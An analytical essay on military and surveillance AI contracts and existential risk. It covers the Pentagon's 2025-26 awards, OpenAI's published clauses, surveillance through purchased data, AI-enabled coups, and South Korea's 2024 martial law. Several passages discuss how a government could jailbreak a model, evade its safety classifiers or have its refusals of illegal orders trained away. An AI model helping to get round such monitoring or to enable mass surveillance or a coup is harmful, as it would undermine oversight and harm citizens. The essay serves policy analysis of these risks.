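# Military and surveillance AI contracts: their bearing on existential risk and long-run priorities

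## Existential risk and what governments buy from AI companies

Military and surveillance AI contracts are agreements by companies to supply governments with artificial intelligence for war, intelligence work or policing. The supplier may be a traditional defence contractor, a data company such as Palantir, or one of the firms behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These contracts raise familiar worries about civilian deaths, privacy, and who answers for a machine's mistakes. Some researchers also ask whether they increase existential risk, which is the risk of a catastrophe in which humanity dies out or ends up stuck for good in a terrible future.

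Whether government AI contracts affect existential risk matters for several decisions. A foundation that funds work against existential risk must decide whether to include military procurement in its programme. An engineer at an AI company may have to decide whether to help with a defence project, and an official may have to decide whether to approve one. All of them need a few concepts before they can assess a contract.

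### Why permanence sets the category apart

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for a good future. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity would be stuck with: extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilization never comes back. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives in a form that has little or no value and no way out.

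Calling a collapse or a dystopia "unrecoverable" is a strong claim. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild even after a nuclear war had caused civilization to collapse everywhere, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they would not. Similarly, anyone who predicts a permanent tyranny has to explain why it would never fall. When assessing contracts with armies and police forces, dystopia deserves at least as much attention as extinction, because the customer is a state and a tyrant would rule through the state.

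To explain why permanence matters so much, Bostrom uses a thought experiment from fellow philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors would continue human history, which might last another billion years.

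Suppose Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and that each life lasts about a century. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100, or 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom acknowledges that he assumes the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Many people reject one of these assumptions, and the large numbers carry much less weight for them.

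Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that some theories about the value of future lives do not clearly make extinction an enormous loss, since nobody would be around to miss the lives that never began. She thinks people who hold such theories would still be likely to call a totalitarian takeover of the world an existential catastrophe, because the regime's victims would exist.

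Her example of such a takeover clearly qualifies as existential, because advanced technology lets an oppressive regime take permanent control of the entire world and most people born afterwards live in misery. A government that uses AI surveillance to control hundreds of millions of its own people is a different case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, classes this as a catastrophic risk and keeps "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover. States with very thorough secret police have fallen before, and a later government can open the files and switch off the cameras. The surveillance state is therefore outside the existential category, even though it may ruin the life of everyone who dies before it falls.

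Nobody can observe that a regime is permanent. Greaves points out that someone writing the year after a world takeover could not be certain the regime would last. Anyone who has to act in advance can only estimate how likely it is to last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers the related case of a regime that might not be permanent, a stable world dictatorship that a revolution has a very small chance of overthrowing. Humanity would technically keep its potential but lose most of the expected value of its future (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), which is bad enough for practical purposes.

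Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to ever reverse. "Very hard" is a matter of degree, so judging whether something is locked in involves estimating how likely it is to be reversed.

### Longtermism, and two ways for AI to go wrong

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go. People who reject this view can still fear extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive. Longtermism makes more difference when preventing near-term harm competes with protecting the long-run future. A longtermist might spend the next dollar on reducing a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent dictatorship, where someone else would spend it on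 preventing next year's wrongful air strikes.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can happen even when everyone means well, for instance because training rewarded something slightly different from the real goal. People fear it might lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the evidence, misalignment makes loss of control more likely, and in the severe scenarios regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts differ greatly on how likely any of this is.

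Power concentration, in which one person or a small group gains control over a state or the world and others cannot check them, does not require misaligned AI. The AI systems involved may do exactly what that group tells them. A drone that carries out an illegal order, for example, is working as the person who gave the order intended. Better alignment research would not fix that, at least if "aligned" only means faithful to the user. This is a large part of why government contracts divide people who otherwise agree about the dangers of AI.

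*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an end point where a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government would fall short of that, since even the most powerful government today does not decide everything, but the guide treats such a seizure as a possible step on the way. An AI contract might help someone overthrow a democracy, which would be a disaster, but several more things would still have to go wrong before the disaster became existential.

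### Four kinds of purchase

"Military AI" covers products with little in common. One is the general-purpose model, the same sort of system that the public uses through a chatbot, which can draft memos, summarise intelligence reports or write code. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI to supply such models, under contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). The companies are to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own.

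The Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support. It had previously mentioned intelligence analysis, campaign planning, logistics and data collection, and the head of its AI office mentioned both warfighting tasks and ordinary business systems. The same award could therefore pay for help with paperwork or with a bombing campaign. The wording of a contract matters because the spending ceiling shows almost nothing about what the government will do.

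Decision-support systems do a narrower job. They analyse, rank or recommend, for example by listing possible targets, while a person formally decides. But an officer who has ten seconds for each recommendation may approve nearly all of them, in which case the software has in effect made the choice. The Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center bought such tools under the heading "Warfighter Decision Support". *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, by the market-research firm Deltek, lists orders under those programs among the causes of a peak in federal AI spending in fiscal year 2023.

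Autonomous weapons do some of the selecting and shooting themselves. In July 2026 Allen Control Systems announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog system to strengthen defences against drones, according to Albon's report on the defence news site C4ISRNet. That claim comes from the manufacturer, and describing a product as "autonomous" does not establish whether a person must approve each attack. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Many weapons that can find and track a target alone still wait for a person to approve the shot, and the same weapon may allow both settings.

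Surveillance and data-integration platforms let officials search records from separate state databases together. Police in the German state of Hesse have used one since 2017, called hessenDATA, which is a version of Gotham, made by the American company Palantir. It links police databases and shows connections between people, places and cases, though some people would hesitate to call much of this AI. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Hessian law authorizing this analysis was unconstitutional because it let police use the tool without strong enough grounds. The court gave the state until the end of that September to replace the law. The episode shows what "recoverable" means in practice, since a court independent of the police could overrule them, and no such court would exist under a locked-in regime.

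The four kinds overlap. A government can run a general-purpose model inside a data platform and use the combined system to recommend targets, and a later software change may let the system attack the targets it recommends. It therefore makes sense to classify a purchase by how the buyer uses it, and to review the classification when that use changes.

### How much money is involved

The best-known count of US spending comes from three academics, Gregory Dawson, James Denford and Kevin Desouza, who publish with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Their study is Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. In a summary of it, Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, report two very different totals:

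| US federal AI contracts | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligated (money that agencies have committed) | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value (if the contracts ran to their full worth) | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

The Pentagon accounts for 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in the 2026 data and for 98.9% of the potential value. Civilian agencies account for far less, with $197 million for the Department of Commerce and $45 million for NASA, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

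Obligations make up less than 8% of the $91.8 billion, and agencies may never spend much of the rest. The 2024 baseline is also uncertain. Denford and colleagues put that year's obligations at $355 million, but the 966% increase they also report fits only the $675 million in the earlier summary. Deltek found $5.6 billion of obligations over fiscal years 2022 to 2024, with defence accounting for 72%. That averages almost $1.9 billion a year, far above the Brookings team's figure for 2024, so the two presumably define "AI" differently. Even so, there is little doubt that federal agencies are buying much more AI than they did two years ago, and that the military buys most of it.

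The four awards of July 2025 add up to at most $800 million, less than 1% of that potential value. The largest vendors include Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, and the last two seldom come up in arguments about existential risk. Looking only at the chatbot companies therefore misses most of the money. But contract size is a poor guide to existential risk, because a cheap licence for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could matter more to the long-run future than a billion-dollar contract for warehouse software.

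### Two views, and the questions that follow

Some researchers think government purchases of advanced AI could lead to a catastrophic war, make AI harder to control, or help a few people seize or keep power permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, warn that a dictator with a loyal automated army and police force would no longer depend on human supporters, who can desert him.

Others hold that the long-run future depends on alignment. They argue that if alignment fails, humanity will permanently lose control regardless of what the military bought, and if it succeeds, people can use the aligned systems to solve their other problems. On this view, a weapons or surveillance contract may be unjust, or even criminal, without affecting existential risk.

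Someone with a particular contract on the desk cannot settle the matter by picking a side. It takes six questions, and they are easier to answer in this order:

1. What is the government buying? The answer should cover the kind of system, the office that will use it, and any limits in the contract.
2. By which route could the purchase lead to an existential catastrophe? The route has to run all the way to extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. A route that stops at a terrible but reversible harm is a reason to object on other grounds.
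3. What would happen without it? If a rival would supply an equally good system a month later, refusing may change little. The difference that an action makes, compared with what would have happened anyway, is its counterfactual effect.
4. What could make it safer? Candidates range from a clause in the contract to an outside inspector or a law, and some of them work only for as long as the buyer cooperates.
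5. How large is the risk, once the earlier answers are in? A rough range with reasons attached is more use here than the word "serious".
6. What else could the same effort do? A long-run priority is a problem that deserves scarce money or work because of its expected effect on the long-run future, and a contract can carry a real risk while the next grant or the next year of someone's career would still do more good elsewhere.

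## How to read a military or surveillance AI contract

The contract is the first place to look for what a government is buying, but outsiders seldom see all of it. More often they have a press release, a few clauses the company chose to publish, or pages with most of the text blacked out. Six questions help readers work out what they can conclude from these sources.

| Question | Why it matters for long-run risk |
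|---|---|
| Which model does the company supply, and does it alter the model for this customer? | A model that refuses illegal orders is a small check on whoever gives them. A company can train that check away. |
| Which uses does the agreement allow? | Drafting memos is a long way from any existential catastrophe. Choosing whom to watch or attack is closer. |
| Do the limits come from the contract itself, or only from existing law? | A leader who wants to keep power may be able to change the law, or find lawyers who will reinterpret it. |
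| Who can see how the government uses the model? | Nobody can object to a use they never hear about. |
| Who can change the system or withdraw it? | The people who agreed to the limits may have left by the time the limits matter. |
| What remedy follows a breach? | Money paid years later does not undo a seizure of power. |

The type of agreement affects most of the answers. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains the main types in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). A US agency that buys ordinary commercial software usually starts from the seller's standard terms, including any usage restrictions, so it is normal for a supplier to limit what the government may do with its product. The Pentagon's four awards of July 2025 were "other transactions", which are flexible agreements for research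 and prototypes that fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Almost everything in an other transaction depends on what the two sides negotiated, so a reader cannot assume that the usual rules cover whatever the agreement leaves out.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded on February 27 by announcing a supply chain risk designation, a label that bars a supplier from defence work on security grounds. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal. It published several clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added two more on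 March 2 after protests from users and AI company employees.

OpenAI has published only excerpts of the agreement. It chose them, so they are probably among the more reassuring parts. A definition elsewhere in the agreement can also weaken a promise in an excerpt.

OpenAI states that it does not supply models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training, but this does not rule out a custom model. Anthropic had already built one, Claude Gov, for classified networks. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, describes it as better than the ordinary Claude at handling classified material but still able to refuse requests. A reader who learns that a company has altered its model still needs to know whether the company changed the model's skills or its willingness to refuse requests.

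OpenAI also runs its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone), and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, an essay by anonymous contributors who consulted a national security lawyer, objects that an AI system in the cloud could steer a weapon over a data link, much as a human pilot flies a drone from another continent. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak (2026), who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, thinks this was never a realistic prospect. He points out that armies want autonomous drones mainly because an enemy can jam the link, so the model has to be on board. He is probably right about wars between capable armies. But a government that sent drones against its own unarmed citizens, which is the case that matters most for power concentration, would have much less jamming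 to worry about.

The main clause allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow refer to the law. For example, the Pentagon may not let OpenAI's system control autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of those requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the system from controlling it. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As *All Lawful Use* notes, the directive does not define "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

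OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not widen what the Pentagon may do with its models. The published text partly supports this, since it cites the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023. But the "all lawful purposes" clause has no date. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that "lawful" would mean lawful when the government uses the system, not when the parties signed. Tillipman thinks the published excerpts cannot settle the point.

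Repeating the law in a contract still has some use. OpenAI could not normally sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches, but Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that the company could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement.

The March 2 amendment does more than repeat the law, at least on a natural reading. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon "understands" this to cover deliberate tracking with personal data it has bought. Critics focused on the word "intentionally". The digital-rights group EFF points out that the government has for years described its mass collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, worries that without a definition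 of "domestic surveillance" the qualifier could negate the prohibition. A government lawyer might also read the sentence's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", as allowing any lawful surveillance, or argue that a single database search is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring". The amendment looks like an improvement, but only a court could settle how large an improvement it is.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The company has not published a clause with this commitment.

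To see how the military uses its AI, OpenAI relies on classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for forbidden uses, and on engineers with security clearance. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) confirms part of this from government records. A contract document dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at its combatant commands, but the government blacked out the document's entire "System Oversight" section. Outsiders can therefore establish that the engineers may be there, but not what they are entitled to see. Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier can know very little about how the military uses its tools. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian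 schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

OpenAI's best protection may be its power to change the system. The company states that it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the set of technical safeguards around the model. A classifier can block a request as soon as someone makes it, which a court cannot do. But the Pentagon's contract covers all lawful purposes, and OpenAI has published no language on what happens if its safeguards block a lawful use. Tillipman finds a hint of the Pentagon's view in a January memo in which Hegseth asked for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military use. She also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees that he hopes good models will keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor to offer to do whatever the government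 wanted. On that account, OpenAI keeps its discretion only as long as the Pentagon would rather tolerate the safeguards than switch to a competitor.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government breaks the terms, but under an ordinary federal contract a supplier normally has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. In March, OpenAI had not disclosed which type of agreement it had signed. Records released since then suggest that the classified work grew out of its 2025 prototype award, which would make it an other transaction, with whatever termination rights the two sides wrote into it. Tillipman's more basic objection is that termination comes after the misuse has happened, and may not even be possible. She cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it,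 the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### Can a shared understanding do the work of a contract?

Barak thinks commentators have spent too much time parsing clauses. He relies instead on a shared understanding between OpenAI and the Pentagon about what the models will and will not do. OpenAI can also run its own safeguards and keep its own engineers on site. He admits that no safety stack is perfect, but mass surveillance takes many requests, so the stack does not have to catch every one. He is glad that the deal excludes the intelligence agencies and that OpenAI plans to start with the least risky uses.

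Barak would prefer that his own company stay out of weapons and spying. He ranks harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI, partly because automated officials would never leak or disobey. He calls the terms of the deal necessary for success but thinks it is too soon to know whether they are sufficient.

Readers who replied to Barak's post were not persuaded. One argued that people write contracts in case their shared understanding breaks down. A landlord and a tenant may both understand that the landlord will fix a broken dishwasher, but the tenant needs the lease when the landlord doesn't fix it. Another reader asked Barak whether he had read the full contract.

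Several replies were about what OpenAI could notice. The critics assumed that the deal involved zero data retention, meaning that the supplier keeps no record of what the customer asks or receives. It is unclear from the published clauses whether it does. If it does, nobody at OpenAI could check a month of past requests for patterns. Because the work is classified, the Pentagon could also hide a project from the engineers on site. And unless the contract gives OpenAI a right to impose its safeguards, the military could lawfully try to "jailbreak" the model by finding wording that gets around its refusals.

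One critic asked whether OpenAI, if it discovered a breach, would terminate the contract when it had a 50% or even a 20% chance of losing in court and might then owe enormous damages. Vague wording therefore favours the government, because the risk of losing could deter the company from terminating even if a court would have sided with it.

Barak replied that a court case was very unlikely, and that one about mass surveillance would at least make the surveillance public. His company already deals with jailbreaks and missing records when it tries to stop people from using its models for biological or cyber attacks. A government attempting mass surveillance would need its jailbreaks to work undetected at a large scale.

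The most damaging reply was that individual requests may show no sign of misuse. A request to match two lists of names and addresses looks the same whether an analyst is cleaning up a payroll or compiling a register of protesters. Each request is harmless by itself, and the harm appears only when the requests are taken together. The critic thought even a 50% chance of OpenAI stopping a Pentagon that acted in bad faith was a big stretch. Barak accepted that surveillance would need different methods from biology or cybersecurity, but thought the same general process of testing and fixing could work. He also agreed that intelligence work would be harder to tell apart from misuse, and saw this as another reason to be glad that intelligence agencies were excluded.

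Whether the safeguards are enough depends largely on how far one trusts the Pentagon. If it acts in good faith, the safeguards only have to catch mistakes and the occasional rogue employee, and Barak's optimism seems reasonable. But existential risk depends mostly on the case where a government is trying to escape every check on it, and such a government would drop a shared understanding as soon as it got in the way. In that case I think the critics are right, at least until OpenAI can show that its classifiers can detect surveillance.

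### The clause that OpenAI says it rejected

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of records on the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Many of the pages are heavily redacted. Besides selling software, the four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on military missions. According to contract language quoted by The Intercept, the Pentagon hoped this would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

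Most of the attention went to an updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it sought models with "minimal refusal rates". Few clauses would matter more for answering the first of the six questions.

Biddle had good reasons to believe that the clause was in force. The lawsuit had asked only for final, executed contracts, and no page was marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, indicated that they had agreed to a version called P00003. The government's lawyer in the case also confirmed to The Intercept that the clause was in the signed agreement.

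A few hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and asked for more time to investigate. OpenAI's spokesperson called the document an earlier draft from the Pentagon and said the company had rejected the wording and never agreed to it. A Pentagon official suggested that someone had misunderstood.

An official release, a matching signature and a lawyer's word may still not establish what a contract says. The signature is the weakest evidence here because it was on a different document. Two drafts can carry the same version number, so a signed page that refers to "P00003" does not prove which text was signed. A careful reader would want the signature and the clause in one complete file, along with every later amendment, because the parties may have deleted the clause in late February after agreeing to it at the start of the month.

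The denials need the same care. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a Pentagon representative said the phrase is not in any "active" contract. That would be true whether OpenAI never accepted the clause or accepted it and the two sides later removed it. OpenAI's own denial covers both possibilities, but the company has not released the full contract that would prove it. TechRadar adds that the updated agreement still refers to mission-focused models, and that large parts of the text are missing.

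For now, the document is strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

Missing documents can also mislead. The government has not yet handed over Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks, which is where an oversight section like OpenAI's would most likely be. The lack of such a section in the records available for those companies therefore doesn't show that they asked for no oversight.

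### The same questions for a police database

The same questions apply to surveillance platforms, but more of the answers are outside the contract. For example, the police in Hesse use a Palantir platform called hessenDATA. Because it is a tool for linking records, it has no trained refusals for the customer to remove. The important limits on its use came from a state law, not from Palantir's terms.

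Limits that rest only on existing law were a strength in Hesse, though they looked like a weakness in OpenAI's agreement. The Hesse law was public, and a court independent of the government could review it. Anyone could read the grounds on which officers were allowed to run an analysis, even if nobody outside the police could see the searches themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling against the law gave the public a remedy that no clause between Palantir and the police could have provided. The people whose data the Pentagon analyses are not parties to OpenAI's agreement either, so they cannot enforce it.

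The answer to the third question therefore depends on who interprets the law. A legal limit is much more effective where independent judges apply it in public than in classified work, where, as Tillipman notes, the government is often the only interpreter at the moment of use.

A platform sold to the military may contain another company's model. Claude, for example, reached the US military partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In such cases, the terms that determine how soldiers or analysts use the model may be in the developer's commercial contract with the platform company rather than in its agreement with the government. A reader who has only one of the two contracts could easily misjudge what is allowed.

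### Data that the government buys

Many privacy rules limit how a government collects information, for instance by requiring a warrant. An agency that buys personal information from a data broker, a company that gathers and sells it, has not collected it in this sense. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, explains in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that US authorities can legally buy such data. If they then use AI to analyse huge amounts of it, they may in effect be conducting mass surveillance of Americans without breaking any law. *All Lawful Use* identifies one main exception, for certain kinds of mobile phone location data, which comes from a 2018 Supreme Court decision.

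Suppose a tax or immigration agency's software contract forbids the supplier's platform to collect data on residents without a warrant. The agency buys records of people's purchases, movements and online searches that a broker has gathered from their phone apps, loads them into the platform and matches them with its own files. It can now look up where a person shops, whom they meet and what worries them, and nobody has broken the contract, because the platform did not collect the data.

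The gap is old, but it mattered less when analysis was expensive. *All Lawful Use* gives the example of a state that wants to know who is writing about a certain dissident. The state could search every message for the dissident's name, but people could evade the search by not using the name. An AI system can instead read the messages for meaning, and it could then give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

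Definitions can create a second gap. According to the same essay, US intelligence agencies use "gathering" to mean building a database and "collecting" to mean searching it. That let a Director of National Intelligence deny under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. A contract that bans "collection" without defining the word could leave the whole database in place.

A clause that closes these gaps has to cover analysis as well as collection and mention purchased data by name. OpenAI's March 2 amendment does mention purchased data, which is probably its most valuable feature. *All Lawful Use* came out before the amendment, so its complaint that the deal didn't address purchased data is now partly out of date. But the clause binds only the Pentagon, and only when it uses OpenAI's models. As Barak himself observes, the agreement does not cover the Department of Homeland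 Security, the immigration enforcement agency ICE or the FBI. Those agencies could buy the same records and analyse them with another company's software, under a contract that no outsider has read.

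## Using the state's AI to seize power

A badly worded contract can do only limited damage as long as every order depends on people who might refuse it. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power, using AI in place of the people it would once have needed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could make this possible even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt one.

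### Why a coup has always needed help

Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

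In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains military coups with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight each other, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters take a radio station and some important buildings, then announce that they have won. If nobody resists, the announcement starts to look true. A tenth of an army can win this way, even if the rest would prefer the old government, as long as each soldier thinks the others have accepted the new one.

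In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. This can take years, and there may be no single day when the coup happens. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. He thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but much less well against executive coups.

Sufficiently advanced AI would remove the need for help in both cases. A leader whose machines can fight and run the ministries doesn't have to persuade soldiers or officials to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society would not cooperate with it. A ruler who could automate strikers' jobs would be under less pressure to step down, and could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

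The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can also control robots good enough to replace soldiers. This AI would also be plentiful. The largest AI company might be able to run about 10²³ operations per second in 2030, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were by then as efficient as the brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies. These figures depend mostly on the assumption about efficiency, but even a million copies would be enough to staff a large civil service.

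### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and accused the opposition of anti-state activities. The constitution lets the National Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to stop lawmakers from voting. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law, and more than 200 soldiers followed around midnight. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls to get in. The Assembly voted to end martial law at about 1 a.m., and Yoon withdrew it within hours.

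The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) gives January 26, 2027 as the date of the appeal verdict. Yoon still says his declaration of martial law was only a warning to the opposition.

The Constitutional Court found that President Yoon told the head of the army's special forces and others to "break down the doors" of the National Assembly and drag out everyone inside (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* is an English translation). The head of the special forces, General Kwak Jong-geun, testified to such a call (The Korea Times, 2025). Yoon's defence minister claimed that the order was about commandos, not lawmakers, two words that sound similar in Korean, but Kwak said this was false. In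 The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, a brigade commander recalled that Kwak passed the order on to him shortly before 1 a.m. The order had therefore moved at least two steps down the chain of command, but the military did not remove the lawmakers. OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) quotes one explanation, that dragging them out was "clearly illegal".

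Other people had already refused or stalled. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes several of them:

| Who | What superiors wanted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Officer in charge of Seoul's airspace | Permission for the troops' helicopters to cross | Refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose, which cost the troops about 40 minutes |
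| Seven lawyers at the military's counterintelligence command | A search of the election commission's servers | Objected that it would be illegal |
| Legal director of the army's 1st Corps | A joint police and military situation room | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Deputy head of the intelligence service | Help with arresting people on a list | Did nothing |
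| National police chief | A police deployment at the Assembly, arrests of lawmakers, and the locations of people on a list | Sent the police, but did not help with the arrests or the list |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command | Removal of the lawmakers | Told troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |

Won reports that no soldier fired at citizens and nobody was hurt. But many people obeyed orders. Soldiers broke windows to enter the Assembly building. Others went to the election commission, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems, despite the lawyers' objections. The Constitutional Court later removed the police chief for trying to keep lawmakers out of the Assembly, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025).

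The military had also obeyed a less conspicuous order before that night, to fly drones into North Korea. In December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison over the flights. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that they were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. People are much more likely to refuse an order when they can see what it is for, and flying a drone over an enemy's territory looks like ordinary military work, unlike dragging a lawmaker out of parliament.

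Even the colonel at the bridge may not have refused. In August 2026 a new team of special prosecutors indicted him for his part in the insurrection, although an earlier team had treated his response as passive or as a refusal. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports his defence that he took the deployment for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately held his troops back. According to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*, he told the waiting units to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. He could have given that order to avoid bloodshed or to prepare the troops to clear a building.

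Observers also disagree about why the soldiers held back. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) credits disobedience in the lower ranks. ThePrint argues that military leaders went along with Yoon and hesitated only when they faced masses of protesters. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. The court's phrase fits the evidence best, because few soldiers or police openly defied the president but many were slow, vague or unhelpful.

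### Which refusals would survive automation?

If AI systems replaced soldiers, stalling would probably be the first check on illegal orders to disappear. A soldier who walks slowly or asks for clarification is hard to punish, and his commander can't know in advance that he will do it. Developers can train an AI system to refuse illegal orders, but a leader could test it privately beforehand and have the refusals removed. Yoon could not have rehearsed the order with hundreds of soldiers without someone leaking it.

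Existing technology could bypass the intelligence official's refusal more easily than the others. His superiors wanted help finding people, and with a platform that already links phone, vehicle and police records, they would need only one cooperative person with a login.

The lawyers' objections are a harder case. An AI system might well have reached the same conclusion about the election servers, but Yoon could have ignored it, since a legal opinion stops an army only if the people who carry out the order care about it. The law can also be unclear at the time. One military official who heard Yoon's calls testified that he at first believed the president was acting legally, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule, according to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment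 Decision Is Worth Reading*, while an AI system with control of troops would have had minutes. Still, the 1st Corps' legal director judged correctly that night, so there is some hope that an AI system could too.

The airspace officer's refusal might even become more reliable if software made the decision. He was applying a routine rule that a flight must have a stated purpose, and software is good at applying such rules. This would help only if the president could not override the software.

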